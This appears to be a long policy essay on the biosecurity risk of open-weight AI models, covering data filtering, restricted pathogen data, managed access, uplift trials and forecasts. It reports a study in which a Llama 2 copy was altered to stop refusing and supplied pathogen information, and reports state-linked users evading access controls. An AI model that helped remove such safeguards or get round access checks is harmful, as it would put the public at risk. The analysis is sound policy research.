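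Leaving data out also protects the public only if no equally capable unfiltered model is available. Righetti and colleagues judge that Evo 2 poses little danger at present, even after retraining, because other public models already do better at some of the relevant tasks. By the same reasoning, leaving data out of Evo 2 can't have kept much from anyone. Every developer able to provide a dangerous ability would have to filter its data, and they would all have to agree on what to remove, to keep that ability from the public.

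Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose a meaningful risk. Some developers therefore make "their best guess" and voluntarily exclude viral data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the question by using an existing test as their target, but they acknowledge that a real developer would have to decide where the boundary lies.

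Wherever the line is drawn, legitimate researchers lose something. A company hosting a model can refuse the public and answer a verified virologist, but a filtered open model lacks the removed knowledge whoever uses it. A vaccine laboratory with its own data can partly make up for this by training the model on what the laboratory needs, for the price of a few reagents.

A developer could also make two versions of a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine knowledge of a chosen subject to one part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part afterwards. Its experiments included removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Maiwald and colleagues see this as an advantage over filtering, because the developer could publish the reduced model and offer the complete one only to trusted users. Doing the same with filtering would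 require training two separate models, which would be very expensive for a frontier developer.

Filtering is worth doing because its cost is low, but it is a poor reason to release a model that would be dangerous without it. Trump and colleagues argue that evaluations before release should consider what a model could do with additional biological data, as well as what it can do when tested. To do this, a developer would privately restore the missing knowledge, test the resulting model and use the results to decide whether to publish.

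## Restricting the biological papers and data themselves

Leaving dangerous biological information out of a model's training data achieves little if anyone can download that information and train the model on it later. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict the information itself. Pannu, the Johns Hopkins researcher, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive virus data, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

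Such restrictions affect every developer at once, and they could also make open models easier to justify. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that there would be less reason to worry about published weights if the data needed to undo a filter were hard to get. The approach suits biological models best because they depend heavily on data. The National Academies expect such models to keep learning from large datasets, and Epoch AI thinks the supply and quality of data limit their progress more than computing power does.

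Long before today's AI models existed, scientists and governments argued over whether two journals should publish two biology papers in full.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on influenza. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The board thought the findings mattered for public health but feared that the details could help someone cause a pandemic, so in December it recommended publishing the papers without them. It also worried that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends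 Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

The recommendation was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service. The journals accepted the cuts in principle, provided the US government created a system for giving the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. No such system existed. In February 2012, an international meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that the plan was impractical and recommended publication, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

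The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after further changes, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

The majority thought that nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near term, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. Countries share information about influenza because they expect others to do the same, and the majority feared that the United States would damage this cooperation if it seemed to withhold useful results.

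The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper could still lead directly to misuse. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous new strain quickly enough for the findings to help. They thought attention to the laboratory results might even distract health officials from what was happening in nature.

On 20 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and health secretary Kathleen Sebelius also supported full publication, as Jef Akst reported in *The Scientist*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

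The outcome was a limited victory for openness. The majority based its decision on the revised papers, and said that certain further details should stay out of Fouchier's. Both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them. The board also said that reviewers should look for such problems early in a project, because the options are poor by the time a paper is ready for publication. It judged what a reader could do with each paper in the near term. A board applying that test today would also have to consider what an AI model could do after being trained on the paper and thousands of others.

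In 2025, *Science* published a study with the kind of access arrangement that was missing in 2012. The study examined weaknesses in the checks that DNA makers run on orders. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that the researchers considered some of their data and tools open to misuse. Microsoft and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, therefore offered these under tiered access.

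### American policy since 2012

The day before the board reversed itself, the US government published a policy on "dual-use research of concern", its term for work whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to look for such risks in the life-science research they funded. In 2014 the government gave research institutions a formal role in this review and paused funding for some of the riskiest virus experiments. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced an extra review for such experiments.

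In May 2024 the White House combined these rules into one broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter replacement within 120 days and suspending federal funding for certain dangerous experiments in the meantime. The order also asked for a strategy on privately funded research. The deadline for the replacement passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

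In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues criticised the American approach. The dual-use rules apply only to institutions that take government money, although companies also do significant research on pathogens. Scientists have to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", and careful people can disagree about that. The NIH has also run many oversight schemes for research that it funds itself.

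These policies mainly govern which experiments go ahead and under what conditions. Once the work is done, most journals and many funders require scientists to share their data openly. The government has begun to restrict some data for other reasons. According to Teran (2026), in the spring edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a November 2025 executive order on AI for science calls for "uniform and stringent" controls on data access for outside collaborators. Teran concludes that even government-sponsored work may not be open.

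### How common safeguards are now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only 3% of 375 biological models have any safeguard. This finding comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which reported safeguards on "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. Villalobos and Atanasov counted filtered training data, refusals, access controls and risk evaluations as safeguards, and found more of them on the most capable models.

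Epoch AI has since surveyed 1,196 models released from about September 2024 onwards and found documented safeguards on 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general language models. Without such models, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models. Epoch AI treated risk evaluations separately this time, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show whether safeguards are becoming more common. It relied on what developers wrote in their papers and did not check how well any safeguard worked.

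Many biological models could do little harm, so a low percentage is not alarming in itself. Another study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the leading tools was therefore both high-risk and fully open (0.23 × 0.615 ≈ 0.14). The two properties are not independent, though, because the researchers considered accessibility when they rated the risk.

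### Security levels for data

On 5 February 2026, *Science* published a proposal to grade biological data by how much it could help an AI system learn something dangerous. A companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *Science* article, describes five Biosecurity Data Levels. These don't correspond to the biosafety levels used for laboratories, despite the similar name.

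| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or people | Registered users, with records of access and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause large outbreaks in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
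| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, working inside a secure system |
| 4 | How viruses with pandemic potential could become more dangerous than known natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance, under the strictest controls |

The restrictions would cover only newly produced data. An estimated 1% of biological data would be restricted, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Pannu. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a broader endorsement, saying that more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference supported data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI.

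Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specifying which virus families, kinds of measurement and amounts of data each level covers. Before collecting any data, the head of a research project would use a simple tool to choose a level. An institutional or regional committee would check the choice within a guaranteed time, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would bind everyone, including private companies.

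This would settle the question much earlier than in 2011, when the argument began after both groups had finished their work. But the proposal's definitions depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system, and Bloomfield and colleagues criticise that same wording in the existing rules. They accept that the board would have to replace it with something more objective.

### How managed access would work

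Managed access means giving a tool or dataset only to users who have passed a check. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue for checking users because checking their requests works badly in biology. Software cannot reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do, so a filter may miss a dangerous design. Their paper, *Know Your Scientist*, proposes three tiers of user checks modelled on banks' rules against money laundering.

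Carter and Butchello have worked out a scheme for biological models in more detail. The developer first gives the model one of four risk levels, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. A model moves up the scale if it has capabilities that someone could misuse, and further up if it learned from new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. The developer then decides whether users may download the model or only send requests to a hosted copy. A hosted copy needs lighter checks, since the host can watch how people use it:

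| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

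Suppose a virologist at a small university wants to download a level 4 model for vaccine research. The application would go roughly as follows:

1. The virologist applies from a university email address, and the host confirms that the university exists and does relevant work.
2. The host checks the virologist's identity by video call or official document, and looks for publications or other signs of a scientific career.
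3. The virologist supplies evidence of the project, such as a grant, and the host may contact a colleague who knows about it.
4. The virologist signs a licence that forbids passing the model on.

If the virologist used a hosted copy instead, the host would also keep records of use. A sudden rise in requests, or requests outside the stated purpose, would prompt a person to investigate. The host could then ask for an explanation or refuse further requests, and some experts Carter and Butchello consulted suggested involving the police in serious cases. After a download, the host would have little to rely on except the licence, which may not be enough, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

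For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work inside a secure system that the data never leave. Researchers would submit their programs, the system would run them, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not for large-scale AI training. The system would also keep a hard-to-alter record of who used which data and when, so that auditors could trace leaks or misuse.

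These secure systems would also have to block the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data. Restricting the data would therefore stop developers from publishing some models, even without a law on open weights.

The developer or host would decide who gets access to a model, and no equivalent of the Pathogen Data Board would oversee them. Universities build most of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey, and few have staff to vet strangers for years after a project ends. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest shared platforms that would host many models and apply the same checks to each. Funders would pay for these platforms, and journals might support them.

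Determined users sometimes get past such checks. Teran notes reports of unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls, but still concluded that companies need to check accounts and institutions. Managed access is more likely to stop someone without money or connections than a government laboratory that can supply a plausible affiliation.

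### Old data and new data

Nobody can withdraw the sequences and papers that are already public. Other databases have copied them, researchers have saved them, and developers have trained models on them. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's newer survey, 46% come with their training data. Scientists can still decide how to handle data they have not yet produced.

How much this would achieve depends on what data future models need. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities require measurements of what viruses do, not just genetic sequences. If so, much of the important data may not exist yet. Teran's report that general biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses gives this assumption some support. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce,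 and that their levels would need revision if models could learn enough from ordinary sequences. In that case, public data would be sufficient, and restricting new measurements would burden researchers without keeping the dangerous abilities from anyone.

The data levels also do little to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models, because developers can still train them on decades of published papers. Restricting new data might keep some future findings out of these models, but only if authors also omitted the sensitive parts from their papers, as the NSABB first asked in 2011.

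Companies are already keeping more biological data private for commercial reasons. Teran describes drug developers that credit private datasets for much of their models' improvement. This secrecy may keep some dangerous abilities from the public, but it also means outsiders know less about what the models can do.

### Costs to research, unequal access and unclear borders

Scientists have reason to expect delays. The NIH already restricts access to human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that its committees can take months to consider a request, that applicants find some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They therefore want fixed deadlines, a right of appeal, and public money for secure systems that small laboratories could not afford to build.

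Academics also have career reasons to release their work openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that committees took years to give credit for open software. Most would not value a restricted release in the same way. The researcher's group would also have to keep paying to host the model.

However, managed access could make some data easier to get. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes American biological data as scattered across separate collections that do not work well together, and proposes connecting them through managed access. Registration does not necessarily deter researchers. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on data from GISAID, a database of virus sequences that requires users to provide an institutional email address and accept its terms.

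Any such system would be hard to run during an outbreak, because health officials in many countries would need data within days. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any organism causing a significant outbreak. Someone would have to decide early, possibly before officials know how serious the outbreak is, and no one could restrict the data again afterwards.

Checks on users tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications, no grant and a little-known employer, but may be the person closest to the next outbreak. Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria and human reviewers for such cases. A hosted model could even help this researcher, who may lack the computers to run a downloaded one. But scientists abroad may not want to depend on a platform run by the US government, and one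 expert Carter and Butchello interviewed said some scientists fear that identifying themselves could make their research a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

It is also hard to decide which data are safe. The levels classify data by what an AI system could learn from them, which cannot be determined from a list of organisms. Pannu and Bloomfield discussed this difficulty in an interview with Lawfare. Vaccine designers also need some of the most sensitive data. Level 1 is broad enough to include new sequences from ordinary plant and animal viruses, so a crop scientist whose work has no connection to human disease might have to register and leave a record of each download. If the board narrowed the level to exempt such scientists, it would have to rely on predictions about which data matter for AI, and researchers have only begun to test those predictions.

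Finally, other countries would need similar rules, because if one laboratory posts a dataset without restrictions, anyone can copy it. Far fewer groups can produce this kind of data than can retrain a model, because producing it takes specialised laboratories and years of work. An agreement among these groups is therefore more realistic than one among AI developers, provided that the countries where they work trust one another to share the data when an outbreak begins.

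## How much open models add to the biological danger

Restrictions on models, training data and new findings all hinder legitimate researchers to some degree. Whether they are justified depends on how much a capable open model would help someone who meant harm, which researchers have only recently begun to measure. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with the best AI models of mid-2025 completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit, and models have improved a great deal since.

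### From test scores to harm

Researchers often express uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve, as a ratio. If 5% of people succeed at a task with only the internet and 10% succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is twofold. The starting rate matters too, because doubling a success rate of one in a million would still leave almost everyone unable to do the task.

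The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk this adds beyond the tools people already have, so it is narrower than the risk from AI in general. It comes from help a closed model's safeguards would have blocked, and it lasts only until another open model provides the same help.

AI models now do very well on written biology tests. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it outscored the human experts. The test measures how well a model answers questions that experts have written in technical language. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

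Good answers are also only part of what an attacker needs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from intending harm to releasing a working biological agent. Along the way, an attacker needs information, materials, a laboratory and the practical skill to use it. A language model mainly supplies information and advice.

Every step in the chain has to succeed. A model that doubles the number of people who get past one step can double the number who reach the end if the additional people are as likely as the others to complete the remaining steps. Novices who have just learned the theory are probably less likely to complete them.

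Of the things a biological attack requires, intent may be the rarest. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, in 2001, killed five people.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues tested what could happen when a developer publishes a model's weights. At a hackathon, 17 participants posing as attackers put openly malicious questions to two copies of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The ordinary copy usually refused to answer. The other copy, which the researchers had altered so that it would answer, gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for. Their paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*,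 concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pathogens that could cause a pandemic, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

The experiment gave good evidence that people can remove a model's refusals once its weights are public. But it could not show how much the altered model had helped, because no comparison group attempted the same assignment with only a search engine. The participants might have found the same information in published papers.

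Peppin and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, two of whom also worked with Gopal. In that study, three groups of three or four students without scientific training questioned chatbots about planning an attack. That study also had no group that used only the internet. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training.

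Some studies have compared people using a language model and the internet with a control group using the internet alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recruited 45 people with varied experience of biology and AI, gave some of them a language model as well as the internet, and had the resulting attack plans scored. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a larger study in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but did not say how many people took part or fully report the result's statistical significance.

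Peppin and colleagues reviewed these studies in December 2024. They concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet, and that biological design tools were still too unreliable and too dependent on expert users to pose an immediate threat. They criticised the evidence behind the more alarming claims as speculative, small in scale or poorly documented.

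These weaknesses also affect the reassuring results. A study of 45 people can miss a moderate effect, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. All these studies measured information and planning, and none tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work. Several of the review's writers worked for Cohere and Mistral, companies that publish model weights, although others came from universities and independent institutes. The writers said it would be "irresponsible" to use their findings to dismiss the risk, and they called for studies of the whole chain.

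### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, ran such a study for the laboratory part of the chain in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no hands-on biology experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five harmless tasks that stand in for more dangerous work. They had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no technical instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

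The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

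Other results suggest some benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the task with the clearest difference, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates on that task were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

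After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but it can't settle whether they get a modest one.

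The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because watching delicate work teaches things that a written description leaves out. In one task, the models often gave participants wrong technical details. On the one task where the researchers could compare them, heavy AI users did no better than light users. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

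The trial tested closed models, but their classifiers were off, so it gives a reasonable idea of what an altered open model of the same ability could do. Moonshot published a model close to GPT-5 in general ability less than six months after GPT-5 came out. So since early 2026, people have been able to download a model that gives roughly the kind of help the AI group had. If the trial is a good guide, that help makes a modest difference to most novices.

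### What the trials leave out

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. A determined person could spend months learning to get better answers. The trial is also more than a year old, and newer models include agents that can plan a long project and operate biological software.

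The work in the trial was easier in some ways than an attacker's would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention.

Experienced biologists did not take part either. They can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, so they may gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic has tested biologists on written planning tasks. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high with the model as with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, which Anthropic reported when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those without it. The difference was significant, but the assessors did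 not consider even the best plans fully workable.

In an experiment published in early 2026, novices who could use language models for up to 13 hours were about four times as accurate on written biology tests as novices with only the internet. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. By contrast, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) compared novices with and without AI in a real laboratory and found no significant difference, though they had only ten participants.

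So far, researchers have found large benefits in written work and small or uncertain ones in the laboratory. This supports the view that practical skill still holds novices back. We can conclude much less about people who already have that skill and mainly lack knowledge or a good plan, because none of these trials tested experienced biologists in a laboratory.

### What forecasters expect

Trials measure ability, but governments also want to know how likely a catastrophe is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in earlier prediction contests. They estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

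The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The respondents then considered 13 abilities that AI might acquire. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

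According to TIME, the respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Most thought AI would acquire these abilities between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, researchers announced that leading AI systems could already outperform virologists with doctorates on the troubleshooting test, and OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, says AI had probably acquired a second of the listed abilities.

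Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk has been around 1.5% since at least spring 2025. But they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. If so, their mistake about the date also makes the 1.5% estimate less reliable.

A later survey supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Active Site's trial before the respondents knew its results. AI had already matched the top team of virologists by then, but the respondents' median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3%. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the second had different respondents and also counted outbreaks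 that caused $1 trillion in damage.

Their predictions about the trial were too high. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and gave new estimates of the yearly risk. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

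Forecasters therefore expected AI to pass tests later than it did, and to help people in a laboratory more than it did. The first error suggests that the danger may arrive earlier than they expect, and the second suggests that passing a test means less than they thought. No one can check the risk estimates in the same way, because the event is so rare that decades without one would be consistent with estimates of both 0.3% and 1.5%.

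### How much protection remains if weights are open

The first survey also asked about safeguards. In one scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. Oddly, this is lower than the 1.5% for AI that passes a troubleshooting test, even though passing the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. Small differences between these medians probably mean little.

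The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline, with two safeguards in place. First, governments would require frontier models to have closed weights, and companies would protect the models against attempts to bypass their refusals. Second, major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

Publishing a model openly would remove most of the first safeguard but leave the DNA checks in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the 0.4% figure for both safeguards together and shows their separate effects only in a chart without numbers. It also treats closed weights and protection against misuse as a single measure, so readers can't work out the effect of closed weights alone.

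The published figures do set limits. In this scenario AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk (1.25 − 0.3), and the two safeguards together remove 0.85 points (1.25 − 0.4), or about nine-tenths of the addition. If weights are open and only the DNA checks remain, the risk should lie between 0.4% and 1.25%, depending on how much of the reduction comes from those checks:

| Share of the reduction that DNA checks achieve alone | Yearly risk with open weights | Share of the risk added by AI that remains |
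|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 100% |
| A quarter | 1.04% | 78% |
| Half | 0.83% | 55% |
| Three-quarters | 0.61% | 33% |
| All | 0.40% | 11% |

If, for illustration, DNA checks achieve half the reduction, the yearly risk with open weights would be almost three times the baseline. The two safeguards may overlap, because some people whom a closed model turned away would also have failed the DNA checks. The more they overlap, the less protection open weights remove. The risk figures are also medians from a group of people, so the difference between two of them may not equal the median effect of a safeguard.

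The calculation applies only if AI has already enabled half of non-experts to produce a virus, which is far beyond what Active Site observed. If models help novices only modestly, keeping weights closed can remove less risk.

### From ability to attacks

Another way to estimate the risk is to break it into parts, as Righetti (2025) did in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti starts with the number of people at each level of scientific training and estimates how many of them could make a virus without being stopped. Righetti then multiplies this by the tiny share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic. The last step is to estimate the deaths.

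Righetti put the current risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. In the main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus, and helps attackers plan. The risk then rises to about 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to about 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%.

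In this scenario, the number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows only sevenfold because Righetti assumes that the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it than biologists with doctorates. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million of those biologists would try in a given year. Nobody has good data on such tiny shares, and if they were ten times smaller, the estimated risk would be about ten times smaller too.

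Active Site's results suggest that the models of mid-2025 fell short of this scenario. The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely, at least for novices with eight weeks and little training in using AI. Righetti, who also worked on the trial, had defined the scenario in terms of completing a whole project, which is harder than the trial's separate tasks.

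### Where the two sides disagree

People who think the danger is overstated can point out that biological attacks were extremely rare long before anyone could restrict AI, even though many people had the necessary training. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen cases in history. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Batalis said. If few people want to carry out an attack, and most of those who do would fail in the laboratory, better information adds little to the danger. Active Site's trial is the best evidence that most would fail in the laboratory. The numerical forecasts are weak evidence against the argument, because they rest on guesses about events that have almost never happened.

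People who think the danger is growing reply that past attacks were rare partly because few people with the motive had the skill. Even a small increase in people with both could matter a great deal, because one successful attack might kill millions. They also doubt that results from mid-2025 will hold for long. The AI group in Active Site's trial got further through most tasks even with models that made frequent mistakes, and later models make fewer. Once a stronger model's weights are public, people can keep pairing it with better software and laboratory equipment for years.

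The first factual disagreement is over what stops most would-be attackers. If it is a lack of knowledge, capable open models remove that barrier for everyone who can run them, but they make much less difference if it is a lack of motive, practical skill or materials. Batalis told Transformer that there have been too few attacks to tell which it is.

A second question is whether AI can replace practical experience. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, was surprised by how well o3 did on the virology troubleshooting test, which asks about problems that people learn to solve through practice. Götting suggested that this know-how may consist largely of scattered facts that people can remember only after years of practice, but that a model can hold all at once. The test results fit that explanation. But participants in the laboratory trial preferred videos to chatbots, which suggests that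 people learn some of the skill by watching and doing. Both could be true, since diagnosing a failed experiment and carrying one out by hand are different skills.

Automation could make manual skill less important. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that remotely operated cloud labs are "dramatically lowering barriers to experimentation" and removing the need for years of training. It says AI may be able to run research without people within a decade. Transformer reported in early 2026 that much biological engineering was still too complex to automate fully. Cloud lab companies can also check their customers, so an attacker who used one would avoid the manual work but face another company's checks.

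The two sides also differ on whom to worry about. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that AI and biology are changing the risk. Several emphasised the wider access that language models give, while others emphasised the specialised biological tools that help experts. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than about novices. If they are right, trials with novices measure the less important part of the danger. Research by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that biological design tools with more potential for misuse were no less likely to be open than harmless ones.

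Repeating Active Site's trial with current models and experienced biologists would help answer several of these questions. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected about 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If 25% of novices with AI completed them, compared with 5% of novices with only the internet, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.7%.

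## Laws and government policy on publishing models

A government that considers the added danger serious could forbid developers to publish the most capable models, which would make step 1 of the argument false. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had no law aimed specifically at open models with dangerous biological abilities. All three had rules or proposals that affected such models indirectly, and most of these depended on officials being able to identify and reach the developer.

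### Where a government could act

| Point of action | Whom a government can reach | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Large developers and the companies that supply their chips | Developers abroad with their own chips, and small training runs, including those for most biological models |
| Decision to publish | Developers that operate or sell in the country | Publishers elsewhere, thieves and leakers |
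| Hosting sites | Companies such as Hugging Face | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and private copies |
| Cloud providers | Customers who rent computers to run or retrain large models | People with their own hardware or a foreign provider |
| Users | Anyone whom investigators can identify | People who run a model privately and have not yet attracted attention |

After a model is published, no single order can cover every copy, and lawmakers have mostly placed duties on developers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have bound auditors and companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress would have created one office to oversee frontier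 models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

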